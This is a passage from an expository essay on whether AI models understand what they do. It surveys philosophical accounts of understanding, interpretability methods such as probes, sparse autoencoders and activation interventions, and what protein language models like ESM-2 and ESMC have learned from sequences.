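A network's design can supply some of the missing unity. Freeborn trained one network to fit curves to Brahe's observations of Mars. It reproduced the planet's apparent motion but gave no information about the shape of the orbit. In another version, he built in an elliptical orbit and had the network estimate its parameters. It put the eccentricity, a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle, at 0.096 and the period at 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. He concedes that how much of this understanding belongs to the network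 is debatable, since the ellipse was Kepler's idea.

### Polyphonic understanding

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reject the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has lost its unity. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes on a shared table, adds its own and leaves. Some jurors are experts and others go by superficial impressions, but in the end the jury has to return a single verdict. The panels correspond to the network's layers and the notes to its features.

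They call this arrangement polyphony, and they think it can be a strength. One language model adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate, near 92, with a separate calculation that the answer ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. So a model that uses a crude rule of thumb may still understand the task. It may also understand the task when a circuit known to perform it is idle, because other circuits may do the same job.

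One definition of understanding is based on "sound circuitry", meaning features, connections and circuits whose structure roughly matches the parts of the subject that matter for the task. On this definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it has sound circuitry, the case activates that circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and the circuitry controls the output. Understanding is deeper when the circuitry is more accurate and general, and stronger when the circuitry more reliably determines what the model does.

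The Manhattan taxi model, whose routes implied impossible streets, shows what the distinction adds. The polyphony paper summarizes forthcoming work in which Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas recovered an accurate map from the model's activations. They traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's own position, which failed on detours and unusually long trips. By their own definition, the model still didn't understand what it was doing when it lost track of that position, so Vafa and colleagues' practical warning stands. The diagnosis mainly changes the remedy, since the model needs a better way to track the taxi's position rather than a better map.

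Freeborn and the polyphony paper agree on most of the facts about networks but disagree about whether unity matters apart from reliability. Suppose a network handles a subject with a dozen overlapping mechanisms and gets everything right, even in unfamiliar cases. Freeborn would still place it below a network that uses one principle, whereas Queloz and Beckmann would see no defect. Freeborn has good reason to prefer a single principle, because success in one area is then evidence of success in the others. With many mechanisms, each needs its own test. A single principle therefore helps the people checking the network, but it is less clear that it increases the network's own understanding.

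### A model that predicts contacts but cannot say why

Suppose that ESM-1b, together with the regression that reads contacts from its attention tables, correctly predicts the contacts in a new protein. This system can't produce a sentence about charge, attraction or anything else that would explain its predictions. The table shows what each account implies about this case, which none of these philosophers discusses.

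| Account | Does the model understand? | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp of connections (Kvanvig, Grimm) | Partly: it relates parts of the protein to each other | Does changing one position alter its expectations at the right others? |
| Abilities (Hills, de Regt) | Partly: it predicts but doesn't explain | Can it predict the effects of mutations that evolution never tried? |
| Correct explanation (Strevens) | No, on present evidence | Does it represent the forces that hold the pair together? |
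| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | To some degree | Is the model, plus a list of its errors, much shorter than the data? |
| Three tiers (Beckmann and Queloz) | Probably at the middle tier, for this protein's state | Is there a general circuit that works for unrelated folds? |
| Four conditions (Freeborn) | Structurally, if the regression is part of the system | Do its predictions survive a switch to distant relatives? |
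| Sound circuitry (Queloz and Beckmann) | Undecided: a correct answer could have a bad basis | Does altering the internal contact change the output as it should? |

The verdicts depend partly on what the model is supposed to understand. In nature, contact between two positions helps explain why certain amino acids appear there. The regression works in the other direction, as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. So if the model uses the contact when it fills in a hidden letter, it has something like an explanation of the letter but no explanation of the contact. In Wei's terms, it might have a t₁ for "position 12 is positive" but none for "positions 12 and 80 touch".

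Freeborn's verdict also depends on what counts as part of the system. He includes a readout only if it is fixed in advance and runs automatically. A regression that researchers fit afterwards is evidence about the model, not part of its competence. ESM-1b alone would therefore not understand contacts in the way that a product with the regression built in would, even though both use the same network. This seems odd, but it follows from treating the whole pipeline as the thing that understands. In his Othello example, however, he credits the model with understanding the board because changing its internal board changes its moves, even though only researchers' probes can read that board. If ESM-1b uses contacts in the same way to predict letters, it should get similar credit without the regression.

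It is also unclear whether the missing explanation has to be in words. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a circuit can embody explanatory connections, so a model that produces no verbal explanation could meet Strevens's requirement. A verbal explanation may not be enough to meet it. If someone connected ESM-1b to a chatbot, the chatbot could produce a textbook paragraph about charged amino acids that had nothing to do with how ESM-1b reached its prediction. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats a system that succeeds but makes up the mechanism as failing to understand why its actions work. The chatbot's explanation could be tested by changing the charges it mentions and seeing whether ESM-1b's prediction changes accordingly.

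### Whether grading changes the subject

Someone who asks whether a model understands proteins may want to know whether it understands them the way a biochemist does. Redefining understanding as sound circuitry, or as meeting Freeborn's four conditions, doesn't answer that question. Freeborn says he isn't analysing the ordinary concept, and the polyphony paper aims to re-engineer it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that disputes over whether AI understands often arise from different criteria rather than different evidence. A new definition can make the evidence easier to discuss, but it can't show that the old criteria were wrong.

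The usual reply is that human understanding is partial and graded too. People who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism often discover large gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain it. Freeborn's physicist can catch a ball on Earth but would probably miss it on the Moon, and most people would still say the physicist understands something about how balls move.

This is a good answer to anyone who denies that models understand on the grounds that their competence is patchy or that they can't put it into words, but it doesn't answer Searle. Fever comes in degrees, but only a living body can have one, so a hot stone doesn't have even a slight fever. Likewise, if understanding requires reference to the world, or consciousness, a system that lacks what is required has no understanding, however good its circuitry.

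The comparison with people is also limited, because abilities that usually occur together in people are more often separate in language models. A person who can explain a method can usually apply it and spot mistakes in it, so Wei's assumption that higher levels include the lower ones is reasonable for people. But the model that added 36 and 59 by combining two partial results described the schoolbook method of carrying when asked how it had done the sum. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it. Such systems are hard to place above or below a person on a single scale, so the claim that understanding comes in different kinds is more useful here than the claim that it comes in degrees.

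Queloz and Beckmann have another reply, based on what people need the concept of understanding for. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it. The model's test scores don't settle this, because the doctor can't tell which past cases were relevantly similar without already knowing the disease. Calling the model a pattern-matcher doesn't help either, because the doctor needs to know whether the patterns follow the causes of the disease or only the wording of medical texts. Queloz and Beckmann argue that any vocabulary that draws this distinction brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

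The argument shows that people need a concept for telling well-founded competence from lucky or brittle competence, but not that this is all they mean by understanding. In their paper on why people care about understanding, Queloz and Beckmann themselves give the concept two uses, finding people to trust and finding people to learn from. They think the need to teach and to earn trust pushes human understanding towards a few principles that can be explained in a conversation. Training for accuracy alone creates no such pressure, and they expect it to produce "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for anyone to follow. A model that predicts contacts but can't explain them would be an example. A biologist might have good reason to rely on its contact map, but would have to learn from someone else why the two parts touch.

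## How researchers test whether a model contains and uses hidden structure

According to several of these accounts, understanding depends on what happens inside a model, which high accuracy doesn't reveal. Researchers therefore test separately whether the model contains information about the hidden structure, whether it uses that information, and whether that use explains its success.

### Reading a property off the activations

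A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a protein language model represents which amino acids are buried inside the folded protein and which are exposed on its surface. They run the model on proteins of known structure, save the activations at each position and label each position "buried" or "exposed". A linear probe then computes

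score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the activations at one position, and the w's and b are numbers that the researchers fit. A positive score means "buried". With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and b = −0.5, the score is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe predicts "buried". Fitting changes only the weights and b, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers then measure accuracy on proteins they left out of the fitting.

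A probe's high accuracy might reflect its own learning, because activations often preserve most of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all of the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, a probe could be a complete structure-prediction program that recovers the amino acid sequence from ESM-1b's first layer and works out the fold itself. Its success would be no evidence that ESM-1b had worked out anything about the fold.

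To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks. Their real task was to identify the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label from the same set, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with these labels, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

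selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels.

In the protein example, researchers could give an arbitrary label to every possible run of three amino acids. If a linear probe scored 95% on the real labels and 70% on the arbitrary ones, its selectivity would be 25 points. A more powerful probe might score 96% and 93%. Its selectivity would be only 3 points, so memorisation could account for most of its success.

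Hewitt and Liang found almost this pattern in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the arbitrary labels, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0 on the first. The first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is which, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech.

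Low selectivity leaves open whether the property is present, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models. The control can also be unfair to a probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on arbitrary labels, so it looked like the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on arbitrary labels comes from the probe alone, because activations that clearly distinguish words also make it easy to memorise a label for each one.

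A better control tests for a specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The control shuffled the labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls.

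Researchers can also limit the probe's training data, because a probe usually needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise arbitrary cases. This is why it mattered that one protein was nearly enough to fit the contact regression on ESM-1b.

Even when the probe has not learned the task itself, the model's training may have contributed nothing to what the probe finds. A planet's velocity is roughly the difference between its last two positions divided by the time between them. A linear probe could therefore recover the velocity from the raw input, so finding it in a network's activations would not show that training put it there. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) notes that even simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of geography. To find out what training added, researchers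 can fit the same kind of probe to the raw input, or to a network of the same design with random parameters.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can find only properties that researchers thought to label, but sparse autoencoders search for structure without labels. They address the problem that a single activation often responds to several unrelated properties. A common explanation is that a network gives each property its own direction in activation space, which lets it represent more properties than it has activations. This can work because only a few properties are present at a time.

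A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the features:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The W's are tables of adjustable weights and the b's are adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces

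‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction. The sum in brackets penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. Another design, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features for each input.

Suppose there are two activations and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far the activations point in each direction and keeps only the strongest feature.

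| Activations | Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Feature kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | 1 | (3, 0) |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 3 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.4 | 3 | (0.84, 1.12) |

The last row shows that a good reconstruction can come from the wrong features. If the network produced (1, 1) by combining features 1 and 2, the autoencoder has found neither and has substituted feature 3. Yet the squared error is only 0.04, or 2% of the squared length of the activations.

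When experts have already labelled the data, researchers can check which features match the labels. Suppose a feature is active at 50 positions, 40 of which belong to binding sites, and the data contain 100 binding-site positions. Its precision, the share of its activity that is correct, is 0.8. Its recall, the share of the labelled positions it finds, is 0.4. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.53.

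The score depends on what counts as finding a label. If those 100 positions are spread over 10 proteins and the feature is active on at least one of them in 9 proteins, recall can be counted by protein rather than by position, which makes it 0.9 and raises F1 to 0.85. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for a structure-prediction model, and the looser one raised the share of labels with a good match from 29% to 53%. With thousands of features to choose from, some will match a label by luck, so Migliorini and colleagues chose the best feature for each label on one set of proteins and scored it on another.

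Most features of language models have no expert labels. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't, and proposes a description of the feature. Researchers then test whether the description predicts which other texts activate it. A description that passes this test is still a guess about what the feature does in the network, because it is based only on when the feature is active.

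The features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. For example, a small dictionary might contain one feature for positively charged amino acids, while a larger one has separate features for lysine and arginine. If a general feature remains alongside the lysine feature, it may stop responding to lysine, because the specific feature already covers it. The label "positive charge" would then be wrong for one of the most common cases. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, known as absorption, among the known weaknesses of the method. Another is that the features can depend heavily on the random numbers used to start training.

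Korznikov and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation. But while the TopK type recovered 43% of the true features, the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

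They then used a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions that had to keep each feature's direction close to a random starting point. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. The restricted versions also did as well as the ordinary ones on a test of editing facts, which checks whether changing features can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

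These restricted directions were only partly random, however. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so training could still determine up to 36% of its squared length. When the random directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 and reconstruction became much worse. Training therefore improves the features, but the standard scores are poor evidence that it has found the ones the model uses.

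In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, descriptions of the resulting features were often about as accurate as descriptions of features from trained models. One possible reason is that text already consists of a few recognisable items at a time, and a random network largely preserves this structure.

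The features that autoencoders found in random networks tended to respond to a single word or word fragment at every layer, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which trained networks clearly outscored random ones, including a study of chess models. So an autoencoder can find learned structure, but a readable description of a feature is not enough to show that it has done so.

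Peng and colleagues think autoencoders are most useful for finding properties that nobody thought to look for. When the property is known in advance, an ordinary probe usually does at least as well. In 113 classification tasks they cite, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than those trained on the original activations. This makes sense, because a reconstruction can't add information. A feature is best treated as a hypothesis about the model, and testing it requires changing the activations.

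### Changing the activations

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as fundamentally correlational, because a model may ignore information that a probe can find. The same worry applies when Rao and colleagues read protein contacts from ESM-1b's attention maps. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) warns that even if attention captures the relevant interactions, the model may not use them when it generates a protein.

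Researchers can test whether a model uses hidden structure by intervening on its activations while it runs. Suppose a protein language model is filling in position 12, and position 80 holds a negative charge. The model gives positively charged amino acids a probability of 0.6, although their overall frequency is only 0.12. If it relies on an internal record that the two positions touch, erasing that record should lower the probability towards 0.12. Adding a false contact with another negative position should then raise it again. Predictions for unrelated positions should barely change, and a random alteration of the same size should have much less effect. If the results matched all these expectations, they would be hard to explain unless the model used the contact.

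Researchers can also change the input instead of the activations. The categorical Jacobian does this for proteins by replacing one letter at a time and recording how the predictions at other positions change.

The simplest intervention on activations is ablation, which removes something. To remove a direction w of length 1 from activations h, one computes

h′ = h − (h · w)w,

which leaves nothing pointing along w. Researchers often ablate the direction a probe has found and treat a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the model needed the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this can go wrong. Suppose a model stores the answer y to a yes-or-no question twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe has found the first copy. Ablation gives (0, y). If later layers use the first copy, the model fails, although the answer is still there. If they use the second, the model is unaffected,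 although it depends on the answer completely.

Real networks behaved in both of these ways. In a task about nested brackets, ablating the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe trained on the altered activations still recovered the depth of nesting perfectly. In another task, ablation reduced a different model's accuracy by only 0.02%. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could do better than chance, and this model lost almost all its accuracy. Because any large deletion can do damage, researchers also need to test the effect of removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random ones reduced it by less than 3%. Information stored in a nonlinear form could still survive the removal of these directions.

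Swapping activations between inputs is a more specific test. A language model might continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he", and the same sentence about a queen with "she". Researchers can save the activations at "queen", insert them at "king" and see whether the model now continues with "she". But copying all the activations also transfers everything else the model represents about the word. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a smaller set of directions in the activations that changes only the pronoun when swapped. Training adjusts these directions until the swaps produce the expected answer.

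Steering strengthens a chosen direction instead of copying it from another input. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote, but the experiment does not establish how the model uses the feature at ordinary strengths.

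### When an intervention gives the right answer for the wrong reason

An intervention can put a model into a state that no normal input would produce, even if each activation has a normal value on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a geometrical argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first activation from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also found that three common intervention methods produce states unlike those from normal inputs in practice.

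Some departures are harmless, because later layers ignore the part that changed. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but can influence the output. They built a small network to show how this happens. It takes four activations and computes three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

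unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers A if its units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two normal states. To change the answer from B to A, a researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
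| Normal A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Normal B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Normal B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, but in the first case it works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every normal state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the change had worked through the network's usual method.

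Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway that is normally inactive. In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They switched the pathways off after a successful intervention to see whether the success had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance when a large distance was treated as a warning sign, because the interventions that used a planted pathway tended to stay closer to normal.

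Methods that search for a successful intervention were especially vulnerable. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on the altered models, most of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathways, and for some models all of them did. This makes sense because the search is rewarded for producing the right answer, whichever pathway it uses.

Their own test forces every unit in the later layers to stay within the range it has on normal inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. This usually identified the false successes if the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was abnormal.

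In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on pushing units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, in a search that could not use the direction known to carry the information. Simple swaps therefore seem fairly safe from this error, though the test can't rule out abnormal combinations of values that are each normal on their own. Successes found by an optimised search need more checking.

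### When a state counts as a representation

Even an intervention that works properly leaves a philosophical question. A state could carry information about contacts and affect the output without being a representation of contacts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to a long tradition in philosophy that explains representation by information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. The usual measure is mutual information,

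I(state; property) = H(property) − H(property | state),

where H is the average uncertainty in bits, before and after learning the state. If half of a set of pairs touch, the uncertainty about each pair is 1 bit. If a feature is on for 90% of the touching pairs and 10% of the others, learning whether it is on reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the feature carries 0.53 bits of information.

A model's internal state can carry information about a property without representing it. Information is symmetrical, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and most things carry some information about many others. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires that the model use the information to perform its task and that the state be able to misrepresent the property.

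The requirement about misrepresentation implies that if a state represents contacts, the model should predict well when the state is correct and make particular mistakes when it is wrong. Researchers could look for proteins in which a probe indicates a contact that doesn't exist, and check whether the model predicts amino acids that would suit the false contact. Such errors would be better evidence that the state represents contacts than a general fall in accuracy, which could have many causes.

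Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with Harding about information and use but thinks success is the wrong test of representation. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Yetman looks instead for a state that plays a causal role in robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that stays the same under small changes in circumstances. He also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map helps explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other.

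Yetman is probably right that success shouldn't be part of the definition. In a trained network, success can still be good evidence, because training improved prediction by adjusting the state together with the layers that use it. If a supposed map of contacts made no difference to accuracy, or made it worse, researchers would need another explanation of why training had produced it. Yetman's emphasis on robustness is also a reason to repeat an intervention on unrelated proteins, since a state that works in only one family might be only a rule for that family.

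### When a set of states counts as a world model

Li and colleagues define a world model by the network's internals, so accurate behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Like Block, they discount a program that only looks up its answers in a table, even if it predicts every position in tic-tac-toe. Vafa and colleagues' tests of continuations and their inductive bias probe, by contrast, measure only behaviour.

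Their main example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. A network processes images from a camera, and its output controls the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its activations into a simplified state of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. "Simple" often means linear, for the same reason that probes are often linear.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model counts as learned if no equally simple function could compute the robot's position directly from the image. It counts as emergent if no simple function could compute the position from the motor commands, since a network trained to output a position would have to contain one. It counts as causal if changing the network's representation of the position changes the robot's behavior in the way a real change of position would.

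OpenAI's early network for predicting Amazon reviews fits the definition fairly well. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network only had to predict the next character. Researchers could make the network generate favourable or unfavourable text by fixing this unit at different values. Li and colleagues call such a model causal but incomplete, because the unit affects the tone but does not determine the next character. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world models, which work for some kinds of input and are not used for others.

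The definition deliberately requires a network to represent only the current state of the world, not the rules by which one state leads to another. A protein language model could meet it by holding an accurate contact map for each protein and using it to predict letters, without representing any of the forces that make a chain fold. Biohub's claim that its models have internalised the rules of folding would therefore need further evidence.

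## What protein language models have learned from sequences alone

Early protein language models carried information about more than contacts. Rives and colleagues, who trained models on up to 250 million sequences, found that the embeddings placed chemically similar amino acids near each other and reflected distant family relationships between proteins. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues reported that some attention tables in several protein models concentrated on pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein. Rao and colleagues measured this with their regression on 20 proteins, which gave ESM-1b its score of 41%.

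ESM-2 came in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Vinod and colleagues note that the better an ESM-2 model was at filling in missing amino acids, the more accurate the structures that could be predicted from its activations. But contact accuracy levelled off in the largest versions, according to Seungwoo Yoo's slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, the 2026 preprint in which Salvatore Candido and colleagues describe ESM-2's successor, ESMC. Yoo attributes the plateau to a training set of only about 50 million sequences.

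### More sequences and more computing power

Biohub released ESMC on 27 May 2026. Its training set of about 2.8 billion sequences is 56 times as large as ESM-2's. According to Yoo, 156 million of the sequences come from UniRef, a standard catalogue of proteins, and about 2.6 billion come from two collections that consist largely of metagenomes. To make a metagenome, biologists read all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents and work out which proteins it encodes, often without identifying the organisms. Biologists have studied very few of these proteins individually.

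The models described in Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* were still trained to fill in hidden letters in protein sequences. The team grouped sequences that were at least 70% identical, which reduces the influence of large families of near-copies. The largest version has 6 billion parameters in 80 layers and processed 6.2 trillion tokens, nearly all of them single amino acids. Biohub's *ESMC* puts the computation at about 2.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

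Candido and colleagues measured structure using Rao and colleagues' method. They fitted a regression to ESMC's attention tables using 20 proteins of known structure and tested it on 20,775 others, counting only pairs of positions at least 24 apart. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computation grew by a given factor. The team had extrapolated this trend from smaller models, and the released models' accuracy was close to the prediction.

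The smallest ESMC, with 300 million parameters, performed about as well as an ESM-2 with 650 million. The 600-million version rivalled an ESM-2 five times its size, and the 6-billion version beat every ESM-2 by a wide margin. So the plateau in ESM-2 was not the limit of what a model can learn by predicting letters.

The reason the additional sequences helped is less clear. They included more members of families the model would have seen anyway, which makes coevolution easier to detect, but they also included new families. ESMC also used more computing power and a somewhat different design than ESM-2, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the data.

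Probes recover distant contacts best from the network's final layers. An enzyme's type is easiest to read from about layers 50 to 60 of the 80, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the preprint. The layer where a linear probe works best need not be the layer where the network first computes the property, so these results don't show that ESMC identifies an enzyme's function without first working out its fold, the shape biologists usually use to explain what a protein does.

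### Features in ESM-2

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) looked beyond contacts by training sparse autoencoders on ESM-2's embeddings. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with known biological concepts, such as binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains.

These features covered at most 143 concepts, or about 18 features per concept if both maximums come from the same layer. ESM-2 may divide the concepts more finely than biologists' databases do, or the autoencoder may have split them. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found evidence of fine divisions. ESM-2 relies on both patterns common to many proteins and more specialised ones. Some features helped to predict a protein's properties but matched no known function, and the researchers proposed testable mechanisms for these.

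Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, linked features to the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to interpret the features. According to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the features most often tracked protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. The prominence of family is a reason for caution about the functions, because proteins in the same family usually have similar functions, and a feature that tracks only family can appear to track function.

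Researchers can test whether the model uses such features by changing them. In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers changed features in the smallest ESM-2 while it generated sequences. This steered the sequences towards zinc fingers, which are small folds built around a zinc atom, so the features do affect the output. However, zinc fingers are easy to recognise from their sequence because the amino acids that hold the zinc occur at characteristic spacings. A feature could therefore produce them by encoding a rule about letters.

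Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, whose activations ESMFold uses to predict protein structures. When they replaced those activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, ESMFold still predicted structures well. When they removed the activations, its predictions got worse. The autoencoder's features therefore keep much of the information ESMFold needs. But the experiment tested what ESMFold uses, and ESM-2 might not use the same information to predict amino acids.

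An experiment by Vinod and colleagues suggests that the two can be separated. They searched ESM-2 for parameters that serve only one kind of structure. Most of their categories came from CATH, a database that sorts proteins by shape, from broad classes such as "mainly helices" down to groups with a common ancestor. They trained 39 masks, each of which set some parameters to zero so that the model could no longer fill in letters for one category but still could for everything else.

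Zeroing less than 3% of the parameters raised perplexity for the broadest classes and the narrowest groups of proteins from about 8.8 to around 20, the level of uniform guessing, and sometimes above 30. Intermediate levels were harder to separate. A search with this much freedom might succeed for any set of proteins, so the researchers also trained masks against random sets. Nearly all of those masks failed, and the one that partly worked raised perplexity by only 2.6.

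ESM-2's perplexity on proteins outside the targeted category stayed normal, but ESMFold's predictions of their structures still changed significantly. ESM-2 seems to contain some structural information that makes little difference to its own amino acid predictions. Predicting a good structure from ESM-2's activations is therefore weak evidence that ESM-2 itself relies on that structure.

Models trained on DNA have learned similar things. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in genomes from all domains of life. Using sparse autoencoders, researchers found features in it that mark the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. They also found features that respond to elements of protein structure, although proteins appear in the model's training data only as the DNA that encodes them.

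### ESMC's features and their labels

For ESMC, Biohub focused on an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on layer 60. Exactly 64 features, or 0.4%, may be active at each position in a protein. Biohub chose the number of features, and its *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* lists dictionary sizes from 8,192 to 131,072 features. The larger dictionaries may split a single feature for metal-binding sites into several.

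GPT-5 agents wrote the labels. For each feature, they received the proteins that activated it most strongly, along with the proteins' structural elements and their functions as recorded in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. The agents proposed a description, checked it against proteins they had not seen, and revised it. The vocabulary therefore came from human biologists, but ESMC had grouped those stretches of protein under the same feature without access to any annotation.

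The agents labelled 3,096 features as structural motifs, 2,984 as sites that bind other molecules, 1,189 as catalytic functions and 1,431 as disorder, meaning stretches of protein with no fixed shape. The counts depend on how one draws the categories, so Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast with ESM's lead scientist, gives about 686 for disorder. By either count, a substantial part of the dictionary describes regions with no fold to predict, so ESMC has learned more than how proteins fold.

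At least one feature in the protein language model ESMC appears to detect more than family membership. Many enzymes have a nucleophilic elbow, a sharp turn in the chain that holds a reactive amino acid in position. Neurohive reports that this turn evolved independently in dozens of families, and that the feature responds to it in 75 of 99 such enzymes, which have 25 different overall folds. A feature that only tracked ancestry should not do this. But many of these elbows also share a short sequence pattern, with a small amino acid at a fixed distance on either side of the reactive one. The feature could be responding to the pattern, the turn or both. Researchers could test this using elbows that lack the usual pattern and places where the pattern occurs but the chain doesn't turn.

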